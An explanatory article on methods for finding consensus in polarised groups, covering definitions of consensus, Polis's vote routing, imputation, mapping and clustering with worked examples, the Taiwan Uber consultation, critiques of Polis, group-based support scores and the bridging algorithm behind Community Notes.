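# Finding consensus among polarised groups: methods, measures of agreement, and use in AI alignment

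## What counts as consensus in a divided group

Consensus-finding methods turn the opinions of a divided group into statements or policies that its opposing sides can all endorse. They range from citizens' assemblies, whose members meet to discuss an issue and write recommendations, to websites where large numbers of people vote on one another's comments. In Taiwan, people used one such website, Polis, to deliberate on regulating Uber (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten projects that the company funded to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems.

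The results are usually percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing which definition of consensus was used. At least three definitions are in common use, and the same votes can count as consensus under one but not another.

### Three meanings of the word

The strictest standard of consensus is unanimity, where everyone agrees. Very few organisations decide this way, though List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, gives the Quakers as an often-cited exception. Unanimity gives every member a veto, which is why the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires only "rough consensus". Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that requiring full consensus would let one stubborn person halt the work by repeating "No!".

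More often, consensus means a large majority. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives the common definition as the agreement of a large fraction of a social group about a topic or course of action. A supermajority rule might require two thirds or three quarters of the votes. The agreement threshold is the level that organisers fix in advance for counting a statement as a point of consensus, and any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. An older IETF document described 51% as too low for rough consensus and 99% as better than rough, leaving a wide range between them. Resnick distrusts head counts altogether, because a hundred people for and five against might still not be rough consensus. The five may have a serious objection that the hundred never properly considered.

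It is also possible to ask where the support comes from, and to speak of consensus only when every opposing group contributes enough of it. The law behind Northern Ireland's devolved Assembly contains a precise version of this idea. For certain decisions the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* requires "cross-community support", which a proposal can win in either of two ways:

- a majority of all members voting, plus a majority of the Nationalists voting (broadly, those who favour a united Ireland) and a majority of the Unionists voting (those who favour staying in the United Kingdom);
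- 60% of all members voting, plus 40% of the Nationalists voting and 40% of the Unionists voting.

Members who designate themselves as "Other" count towards the total but not towards either camp. A member can change designation only by joining, leaving or switching a political party, which makes it hard to change camps for a single vote.

International standards bodies define consensus in a similar way. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, defines the term as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". A note adds that this need not imply unanimity. The definition allows for a few scattered objectors, but sustained opposition from one important interest can prevent consensus however many others agree.

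### The same votes, counted two ways

Suppose 1,000 people, split into a camp of 600 and a camp of 400, vote on two statements. Everyone in the larger camp and 20% of the smaller camp agree with statement A, for a total of 600 + 80 = 680 people. In contrast, 75% of the larger camp and 70% of the smaller camp agree with statement B, for a total of 450 + 280 = 730 people.

Two measures summarise these votes. Overall support is the share of all participants who agree. Lowest-group support is the share who agree in the group that agrees least. B leads on both measures.

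If the larger camp instead has 800 of the 1,000 people and the percentages within each camp stay the same, A has 800 + 40 = 840 supporters and B has 600 + 140 = 740.

| Camp sizes | Statement | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Overall support | Lowest-group support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | A | 100% | 20% | 68% | 20% |
| 600 and 400 | B | 75% | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| 800 and 200 | A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 20% |
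| 800 and 200 | B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 70% |

A has gone from five points behind B to ten points ahead in overall support because the larger camp's share of the population has grown. Neither camp has changed its view of either statement, and four in five members of the smaller camp still reject A. If *p* is the larger camp's share, overall support is 0.2 + 0.8*p* for A and 0.7 + 0.05*p* for B. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, and A leads above that. Lowest-group support stays at 20% for A and 70% for B whatever the camp sizes.

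Whether these statements count as consensus depends on which of the three meanings is used. Both fail under unanimity. A two-thirds supermajority rule accepts both in either population. The Northern Irish test passes B and rejects A in both populations, because A's 20% support in one camp is below the 40% that the second route requires. That route can still pass a statement that most of the smaller camp opposes. In the 600/400 population, a statement supported by the entire larger camp and 45% of the smaller one would pass with 78% overall support. A rule requiring support within every group therefore also has to specify how much support is needed.

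One argument for preferring A in the 800/200 case is that it pleases 100 more people. Majority rule is partly justified on the same utilitarian grounds, since in a choice between two options it satisfies the most voters. List points out that this argument applies only if everyone has an equal stake in the decision. If the statement concerns the smaller camp's language or religion, for example, the stakes are unequal and the extra 100 supporters count for less. Someone who thinks the stakes are equal does not have this reason to let a fifth of the population outweigh the rest.

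Bakker and colleagues treat this choice as a sliding scale, borrowed from welfare economics. The scale runs from methods that maximise a group's average agreement to methods that maximise the agreement of its most dissenting member. Methods in between reward a high average but also penalise inequality, to a degree that the designer sets.

Lowest-group support protects only the groups that someone has defined. One of the OpenAI-funded teams found a small number of people in every session who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI reported that majority voting led to outcomes these people strongly disagreed with. If such people made up 5% of every political party, a breakdown by party could show 95% support in each one without revealing a distinct minority.

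### Disagreement and dislike

"Divided" needs to be defined as carefully as "consensus", because it can mean two things. Camps can want very different things, which political scientists call ideological or issue polarisation. They can also dislike and distrust each other, which is called affective polarisation. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, much of the research has used "political polarisation" for both, and two thirds of studies do not define the term.

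Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argued for measuring partisan dislike directly. They used the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for no particular feeling. They also used surveys that asked how people would feel if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. American partisans' ratings of the opposing party had fallen over the decades, while ratings of their own party had changed little. Policy views explained only a modest part of this, since people's positions on economic policy were weakly related to how they felt about the other side, and the link had barely strengthened over time. Iyengar and colleagues thought party identity itself, stirred up by negative campaigning, was the likelier cause.

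Researchers still argue about how far ordinary voters have moved apart on policy. Part of the apparent movement may be sorting, in which people's party affiliations come into line with opinions they already held. Sorting makes the two parties look more different even if nobody's views have become more extreme. There is less doubt that hostility can grow without a widening gap on policy. Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues reach this conclusion in *The evolving study of political polarization* (2026), a review covering several disciplines. They also describe false polarisation, in which people overestimate the differences between groups.

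If 70% of each camp endorses a policy, the camps overlap on that policy but may still loathe each other. Showing that hostility has fallen requires separate evidence, such as feeling-thermometer ratings from before and after. False polarisation gives some reason to expect that camps which look irreconcilable agree on more than their members suppose. A vote can reveal this agreement without changing anyone's mind.

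### Finding agreement and creating it

Aggregation, as in elections and polls, combines people's separate votes or rankings into one result without requiring them to change their minds. In deliberation, people receive information, hear others' reasons and may revise their views before judging. Miller's *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) presents the two as rival conceptions of democracy, one based on the sum of individual preferences and the other on open discussion that leads to an agreed judgement. An opinion poll can show the balance of opinion but gives nobody a chance to discuss it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes.

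Aggregation can only find agreement that already exists, and sometimes it gives no coherent answer. Suppose a third of voters prefer *x* to *y* to *z*, another third prefer *y* to *z* to *x*, and the rest prefer *z* to *x* to *y*. Two thirds of the voters then prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. Whichever option the group picks, a two-thirds majority would rather have a different one. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it is a reason not to read too much into a large majority for one option over one rival.

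Deliberation may help here even if people still disagree about what to do. List distinguishes substantive consensus, where people want the same option, from meta-consensus, where they agree on what the disagreement is about. A group might fail to settle on an energy policy but agree that the dispute is about trading off the economy against the environment. Suppose everyone then places the options along a single line between those two priorities, picks a favourite point, and likes options less the further they lie from it. Then the cycle above cannot arise, and, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote.

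Discussion may create agreement, but whether it does is an empirical question. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of group discussion, and then ask the same questions again. List interprets the results as showing that opinions tend to change but do not normally become unanimous. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) adds that discussion can rearrange opinions in complex ways that the standard measures of polarisation may miss.

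List distinguishes three models: one in which people only vote, one in which they only talk until they reach a decision, and a mixed one in which they talk and then vote. Most current systems are mixed in some way. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) says that in many public decisions, voting is only the final step and should not replace deliberation. The mixtures vary, as a comparison in *Habermolt* (2026) shows. Members of a citizens' assembly speak and make written submissions, and the assembly produces a report or recommendation. Users of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, write down their opinions and receive a draft consensus statement, which can change within a round. Polis is closer to the voting-only model, since its main inputs are votes and its main output is a map of opinion, but its users read other people's comments as they vote.

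The final percentage in a mixed process measures support among people who have read the briefing and weighed the arguments. The wider public has done neither and might answer differently.

### From votes to a published figure

Most of these methods follow roughly the same steps. Organisers first collect votes on a set of statements and store them in a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Each cell holds agree, disagree or pass, or is left blank. Organisers then divide the participants into demographic segments, based on a trait such as age, religion or party, or use an algorithm to form opinion groups of participants who voted alike.

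Once the groups are identified, the organisers can score the existing statements. Ranking them by support from people who usually disagree, instead of by total support, is a form of bridging. Alternatively, a person or a language model can draft a group statement, a new text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. A person or a rule then chooses which statements to keep. The last step is to measure how many people support the chosen statements, overall and within each group.

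Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, followed all of these steps with members of the US public to write guidelines for AI assistants, and added discussion, expert review and a round of public revision. OpenAI reported that every guideline from this process had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans. The meaning of that figure depends on who voted, what they had read beforehand and what they were agreeing to.

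## Sorting people into opinion groups by their votes: how Polis works

Polis collects votes on short statements and uses them to sort the voters into opinion groups. The software doesn't analyse the content of the statements. Small and colleagues note that the same method would therefore work on pictures or audio. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand as, say, left and right, but the groups do depend on choices that the developers and organisers make, some of which matter a lot.

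### Statements and moderation

An organiser starts a conversation by writing a prompt, preferably an open one such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone. Small and colleagues left out reply threads partly to stop individuals from dragging a conversation off topic.

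Under strict moderation, a new statement reaches other participants only after the organiser approves it. Otherwise, it appears at once and the organiser can remove it later. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined the vote records of 119 Polis conversations and found that about half used strict moderation. The median organiser wrote 23 seed statements before opening the conversation.

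Moderators have a great deal of power over what people vote on. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, though a few very large conversations raise that figure. Participants get no notice of a rejection. Some evidence suggests that moderators were not mainly suppressing controversy. Rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement, which is consistent with moderators removing unclear or irrelevant material. This evidence doesn't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote.

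### Choosing the next statement

The median conversation in Gelauff's collection has 128 statements, and the median participant casts 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. Most people therefore never see most of the statements, and the order matters. Polis draws each person's next statement at random, with the odds weighted by this formula:

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

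*N* is the number of votes that the statement has received so far. The other parts work as follows:

- *a* is the estimated share of agree votes, (agrees + 1)/(*N* + 2). It pushes down statements that nobody supports.
- *p* is the estimated share of passes, (passes + 1)/(*N* + 2). Many passes suggest that a statement is confusing or beside the point.
- *E* is the statement's extremity, meaning the distance from the centre of the opinion map to an imaginary participant whose only vote was to agree with it. Statements with a high *E* help to place people on the map.
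- The last factor favours new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1.

Squaring the product widens the gaps between statements' priorities. A new statement starts with *a* and *p* both at one half, so if *E* is 0 its priority is (½ × ½ × 1 × 9)², or about 5.1. A statement with ten agrees, ten disagrees, no passes and the same *E* scores about 0.5, so the new one is about ten times as likely to come up next.

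The formula strongly favours agreement over disagreement. Gelauff calculates that, with extremity held equal, a statement with ten agrees has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagrees. With thirty votes each, the ratio is 961. This is an efficient way to look for common ground, but Polis soon stops showing statements that every group rejects, even though these are also points of agreement. Early passes can also make a statement much less likely to be shown. *Comment Routing*, documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, mentions a debate about whether this happens to expert opinions because people pass on technical language.

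Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. The routing formula may be the cause, or people may prefer to write things that others will accept. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug made Polis give every statement the same odds of being shown, and Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones to test the formula's effect.

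### Filling in the missing votes

In the vote matrix that Small and colleagues describe, an agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose six people in a small town vote on four statements. (Polis needs dozens of people and tens of statements to work properly, so this is only to show the arithmetic.)

| | A: Close the high street to cars | B: Shops need the parking | C: Run buses later | D: Move the market to Sunday |
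|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cara | +1 | | +1 | |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Eve | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Finn | −1 | | +1 | |

The next step needs a number in every cell, so Polis fills each blank with the average of the votes in that column. Two people agreed with B and two disagreed, so Cara and Finn each get 0. The same happens with D.

Real vote matrices are far emptier. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) lists a Polis conversation on climate policy in Austria in which 1,756 people cast 133,048 votes on 1,039 statements. Only 7% of that matrix's roughly 1.8 million cells hold a vote, and the software fills in the rest with made-up values.

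Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to this on democratic grounds because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Polis also assumes that a statement's author agrees with it, and records this as a vote even though the author never cast one. Gelauff predicted authors' views of their own statements from their other votes, and in 18.5% of the cases with enough data, the prediction was that the author disagreed. Some of those predictions will be wrong, but others may reflect people submitting views they do not hold.

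Filling blanks with averages also places people who have voted on very little near the centre of the map, alongside people with middling opinions. This happens because the calculation begins by subtracting each column's average from every cell in it, which turns the filled-in cells into zeros. To reduce this clumping, Polis removes participants with fewer than seven votes, a number that Small and colleagues chose from experience and call somewhat arbitrary. According to Gelauff, the software makes an exception for people who have voted on everything available to them.

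*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation* proposes a test of whether a method for filling in missing votes preserves the opinion groups. The test groups everyone with at least ten votes twice, once on their actual votes and once on the completed matrix, and measures how well the two groupings match. A poor match would suggest that filling in the votes had erased the original groups.

### Drawing the map

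Each person in the town now has four numbers, one per statement, so each person is a point in four-dimensional space. A conversation with 100 statements has 100 dimensions. Principal components analysis (PCA) reduces these to two, which can be shown on a screen. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of its map.

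In the example, the first axis contrasts A with B, because the people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. It accounts for 65% of the variation in the completed matrix. The second axis is D and accounts for 29%. Everyone agrees with C, so it does not affect anyone's position.

Ana and Ben sit at 1.40 on the first axis, and Dev and Eve at −1.40. Cara voted the same way as Ana and Ben on A but sits at 0.79 because she did not vote on B. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person voted on. Cara voted on two of four, so the factor is √2 and she moves out to 1.11. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements would have their position doubled.

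The correction amounts to assuming that people's missing votes would have been about as distinctive as the ones they cast. Small and colleagues added the square root because *C*/*C*ₚ alone pushed people too far out early on. They concede that the correction can still push people too far out even with the square root, because the routing formula tends to show divisive statements first, which makes early votes unusually revealing.

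They also reported a bug that made the software count statements moderators had rejected as if everyone had voted on them. In a conversation with 100 live statements and 100 rejected ones, a participant who had voted on 25 would count as having voted on 125 of 200, and the factor would drop from 2 to about 1.3. In heavily moderated conversations the correction almost vanished, so participants who had cast few votes stayed near the centre. According to the 2021 paper, a later release would fix the bug.

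A two-dimensional map also omits some of the variation in votes. The two axes in the example miss only 6% of it, but in Taiwan's Uber conversation the first axis captured 22% and the second 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the variation therefore had no effect on where people appeared on the map or how they were grouped. Much of it may have been individual quirks not worth mapping, but two people who differed sharply on a secondary issue could still appear side by side. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for the kind of yes-or-no data Polis collects.

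### Forming the groups

Polis groups people by their positions on the map, using a method called k-means. The Computational Democracy Project's *K-means* describes the aim as minimising the average distance between a group's members and its centre. The usual procedure places *K* centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

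Polis sorts people by their votes in two passes. The first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data needed to redraw the map. The second combines these clusters into two to five opinion groups.

Polis chooses among those four options using the silhouette coefficient, which compares people's distances to their own group with their distances to the nearest other group. With Ana, Ben and Cara in one group and Dev, Eve and Finn in the other, Ana is on average 1.5 units from her own group and 3.0 from the other. Her silhouette is (3.0 − 1.5)/3.0, or 0.5. A value near 1 indicates a tight, well-separated group, and a value near 0 means a person is on a boundary. Polis picks the number of groups with the best overall score. As votes keep arriving, a new number has to score best four times in a row before the display changes.

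The software then looks for statements that distinguish each group. It estimates the probability that a group member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), and divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group. All three people in Ana's group agree with A, which gives 4/5, and nobody in the other group does, which gives 1/5. The estimated probability of agreeing with A is therefore four times as high inside the group as outside it. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a statement can't reach the top of the ranking on only a few votes. It repeats the calculation for disagree votes, but uses the results only if it finds no distinctive statement that the group agrees with.

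Statement C has a ratio of 1 and represents neither group. Polis uses a separate score, the group-informed consensus, to find statements like C that every group supports.

### How stable are the groups?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* states that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It describes k-means as a very old and simple method that can find only limited kinds of patterns, but says the developers keep it because it is predictable and easy to interpret. Grossi worries that k-means, because it minimises total distance, can place some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Other clustering methods include fairness conditions meant to prevent this.

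A more basic limitation is that Polis compares ways of splitting participants into two to five groups and never tests the option of a single group, so it will normally divide even a population that has no real camps. Of the 114 conversations in which Gelauff could read the reported number of groups, 85 had two. Two groups in a Polis report are therefore weak evidence that the public has split in two.

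Gelauff also tested whether the final votes determine the number of groups. In a live conversation, each new calculation starts from the result of the previous one, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final vote matrix alone, keeping the other settings the same. The number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Changing only the random starting points produced identical groupings in almost 98% of the conversations, so randomness does not explain these differences. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. The files that Polis exports omit the intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from them.

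Polis's developers are moving its calculations from the original program, written in Clojure, to a new one in Python. A contributor, jucor (2026), documented 15 differences between the two versions in *Per-discrepancy test infrastructure* and rated five as critical. Replacing the PCA routine hardly mattered, and in one dataset the largest shift in anyone's position was about 0.06% of the map's range. The new version's different minimum number of votes and its lack of the four-in-a-row rule had a larger effect, changing the number of groups.

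None of this affects overall support, which is calculated without groups, but it does affect any figure broken down by opinion group. Suppose 70% of a group supports a statement and a second analysis splits that group in two. Unless support is exactly 70% in both new groups, it will be below 70% in one of them, so lowest-group support can fall without anyone changing a vote. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. *red dwarf*, an open-source library, makes this easier by reproducing the standard Polis steps and offering several alternative algorithms.

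### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 public consultation on whether and how Uber should operate legally in Taiwan. It was part of vTaiwan, a consultation process that activists and programmers from a group named g0v had set up after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of protest in 2014. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach people of different regions and genders.

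Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators cut these to 98 by removing unclear, irrelevant or repetitive ones. They were stricter than organisers would be now, because Polis did not yet have its routing formula and they did not want to waste people's time. Applying the seven-vote rule left 1,238 participants.

Two groups appeared, one in favour of Uber and ride-sharing apps and one against. The group against complained of unfair competition with taxi companies, lax regulation and danger to the public. The group in favour preferred Uber's service, thought its drivers were safer and considered it regulated enough already. The map's second axis seemed to track attitudes to regulation in general and was largely independent of what people thought of Uber.

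Both groups nonetheless supported statements that drivers should carry liability insurance for passengers, that safety comes first, and that the government should regulate transport fairly without protecting vested interests. Even most taxi drivers saw Uber's arrival as an opportunity to improve services.

Wording made a large difference. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues see this as an advantage of Polis over a fixed opinion poll, which might have asked only the divisive version. That seems right, although some of the agreed statements commit people to much more than others. A ministry could write down a policy of compulsory insurance, but "fair regulation" appealed to both sides even while they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough.

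It is less clear what the government did with the results. vTaiwan was meant to move from online voting to face-to-face dialogue and then to law. Small and colleagues call it the most consequential use of Polis in government decision-making and say the method helped produce national legislation, but they do not identify the rule that Taiwan adopted on Uber or show which agreed statements shaped it. So although their account is good evidence that opposing groups shared some positions, it is much weaker evidence that Polis changed the law.

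### Whether separate agreements add up

In *Computing consensus* (2026), Janet Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, questions whether Polis finds consensus at all. The paper begins with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city that tried Polis once and gave it up. The software had reported consensus among statements that, he wrote, had "no substantive connections" with one another, and he thought real consensus required discussion in person.

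Connor builds a broader argument on this complaint. In older theories of democracy, people reach consensus by talking, which is part of what makes the result theirs. The developers of Polis instead treat consensus as a pattern already in the data that only needs to be found. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus" because people vote on anonymous statements stripped of context and never have to answer an opponent or negotiate over conflicting interests.

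Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, has given two reasons for banning replies. He has argued that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting lets them take part with little effort. In an earlier blog post, he wrote that having no replies "gets you a matrix", which machines are good at analysing. Connor takes this second reason as a sign that the software's technical requirements shaped the idea of democracy. But the two reasons are compatible, since a format chosen for convenience could still let more people take part.

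Some parts of Connor's critique are weaker than others. Connor describes consensus statements as those with the most agree votes within each opinion group, which conflates two separate outputs. Small and colleagues describe one measure that finds what is distinctive about a group and another that finds what all the groups support. The agreed statements are also not always vague. Connor lists the ten with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of them, which 509 people supported and 23 opposed, demands that officials with connections to a project abstain from voting on it. A local government could act on that demand whether or not it is related to the other nine statements.

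The strongest reply to Connor is that Polis can be one stage of a longer process, giving people a starting point for discussion. Small and colleagues describe its output as a map for later stages, and vTaiwan planned face-to-face dialogue after the online vote. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants, to inform a national climate assembly that met over six weekends. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, go further and use people's online votes to form in-person discussion groups, a method they tried in vTaiwan.

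This reply concedes that fitting the statements together is left to the later discussion, so it fails when organisers skip that discussion and publish the map as their finding. De la Rive Box's objection then applies, because a list of popular statements may not be a programme that anyone supports. If five statements each have 80% support, a different fifth of the participants may reject each one, leaving nobody who agrees with all five. An organiser could check by counting the people who agreed with every statement on the list, but in a matrix as empty as the Austrian one, few people are likely to have voted on them all.

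## Scoring a statement by its support across groups

Once people have voted and the groups are fixed, organisers need a score to rank the statements. The common scores can disagree about which statement did best. Suppose 1,000 people fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100, and all of them vote on three statements:

| Statement | Group of 600 | Group of 300 | Group of 100 | Overall support | Lowest-group support | Gap between groups | Product |
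|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 20% | 83% | 20% | 75 points | 0.15 |
| B | 74% | 72% | 70% | 73% | 70% | 4 points | 0.37 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 75% | 82.5% | 60% | 35 points | 0.43 |

Overall support puts A first, lowest-group support puts B first, and the product, which is the basis of Polis's score, puts C first.

### Four scores and what they value

In these formulas, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the shares of each group that agree, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the groups' shares of all participants.

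- Overall support is *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ. For A, this is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83.
- Lowest-group support is min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).
- The gap is max(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) − min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).
- Group-informed consensus, the Polis score, is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where *p* for each group is (1 + agrees)/(2 + votes).

Overall support counts every person equally, whatever their group. A beats C by only five people, because it has 60 more supporters in the middle group but 55 fewer in the smallest, where four in five people reject A. Someone who prefers A must think that those five extra supporters matter more than the smallest group's opposition.

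Lowest-group support gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Konya and colleagues compare it to the egalitarian rule in welfare economics of judging a society by its worst-off member, with groups in place of people. Choosing B over C raises support in the middle group from 60% to 72% but loses 95 supporters overall. That may be worthwhile if any group could wreck an agreement by walking away, as in the peace negotiations that partly inspired their work. It is harder to defend if the groups are rough categories with no common interest. The minimum is also sensitive to sampling error, since a small group can have the lowest measured support by chance.

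The gap is useful only alongside another score. A statement that 5% of every group supports has a gap of zero, although almost everyone rejects it.

The product is a compromise. Doubling support in one group doubles the score, whether the rise is from 20% to 40% or from 40% to 80%, so an extra percentage point raises the score more in a group with low support, but gains in the other groups still count. C scores highest because its 95% support in the largest group and 75% in the smallest make up for its 60% in the middle one.

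The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority". According to this documentation, the score is more likely to select an option with 70–80% support in every group than one that a couple of large groups push through. The example only partly supports this claim, because the product ranks A last but puts C above B, the statement with 70–80% support in every group.

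The added 1 and 2 in the Polis formula have little effect in groups this large, changing the three products to 0.16, 0.37 and 0.42. They matter more when there are few votes. A group that has not voted on a statement counts as 50% in favour. If all 100 voters in a group disagree, the group's factor is 1/102, or about 0.01, but with only five voters it is 1/7, or about 0.14. Unanimous disagreement in a very small group therefore lowers a statement's score less than it would in a larger one, even though the formula has no explicit weight for size.

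The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is 0.8² = 0.64 with two groups and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.50 with two groups corresponds to about 71% support in each group, while a score of 0.40 with five groups corresponds to about 83%. Taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of groups, removes this effect and gives 0.8 for both conversations in the first example. The correction is unnecessary for ranking statements within a single conversation.

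### An adjustable score

Konya and colleagues used lowest-group support to choose the responses that became their guidelines for AI assistants. They point out two weaknesses: it ignores the size of the groups, and the least favourable group determines it entirely. An appendix to their paper offers a more flexible formula, which they call a representation metric:

*R* = (*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ), where *w*ⱼ = e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

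This is a weighted average of the groups' support, where *b* is the lowest-group support. β controls how much a group's size affects its weight. At β = 1, the group of 600 has six times the weight of the group of 100. At β = ½, it has about 2.4 (√6) times the weight, and at β = 0 the two groups count equally.

The parameter α controls how much extra weight goes to groups with low support. At α = 0 they get none. At α = 5 and β = 0, the largest group has only about a fortieth of the smallest group's weight in A's score, because its support is 75 points higher. As α grows, everything except the least favourable group drops out. Applied to the three statements, the formula gives:

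| α | β | What the score becomes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall support | 83% | 73% | 82.5% |
| 0 | ½ | Average weighted by the square root of group size | 76% | 73% | 79% |
| 0 | 0 | Plain average of the groups | 65% | 72% | 77% |
| 5 | 0 | A softened version of lowest-group support | 24% | 72% | 68% |
| Very large | 0 | Lowest-group support | 20% | 70% | 60% |

When β is 0, C leads if α is below about 2.4, and B leads if it is above. The votes can't determine which side of 2.4 α should be on. Konya and colleagues call the choice of metric an open question whose answer may depend on the situation. An organiser who sets α and β after seeing the votes could pick the winner, so it makes sense to fix them beforehand.

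### Bridging without fixed groups

Bridging-based ranking gives higher scores to statements supported by people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya proposed the idea for social media in 2022, according to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*, suggesting that Facebook could reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences. The best-known working system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter's Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

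The system does not sort people into groups. Instead, it places every rater and every note on a single axis of viewpoint, using only the ratings. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the general mean.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which reflects how generous this rater is with every note.
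- *i*ₙ is the note term, which reflects how helpful people find this note after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the viewpoint axis. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, then scores notes by the note term. A simplified example shows why this favours bridging. Raters sit at only two points on the axis, +1 and −1, they are equally generous, and the general mean is 0.4. Everyone at +1 rates note P helpful (1) and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful (0). A note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Note Q averages 0.9 in both groups, so its note term is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0.

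Q's note term is five times P's. It would still be five times P's if the camp at +1 had nine times as many raters, even though 90% of P's ratings would then be "helpful". In this simplified case, the note term is the unweighted average of the two camps' mean ratings, minus the general mean. Because it uses an average rather than a minimum, a note that averages 1.0 in one camp and 0.6 in the other scores the same as a note that averages 0.8 in both.

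X's current rules include a separate limit on lopsided notes. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass further checks, including a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

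The real calculation also pulls the terms towards zero, so that a few ratings do not have too much influence. It pulls the note term five times as hard as the viewpoints, so the software explains a favourable rating by a shared viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If *r* is the average amount of a note's ratings left unexplained by the other terms, then after *k* ratings the note needs an *r* of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*), which is 0.76 after ten ratings and 0.44 after a hundred.

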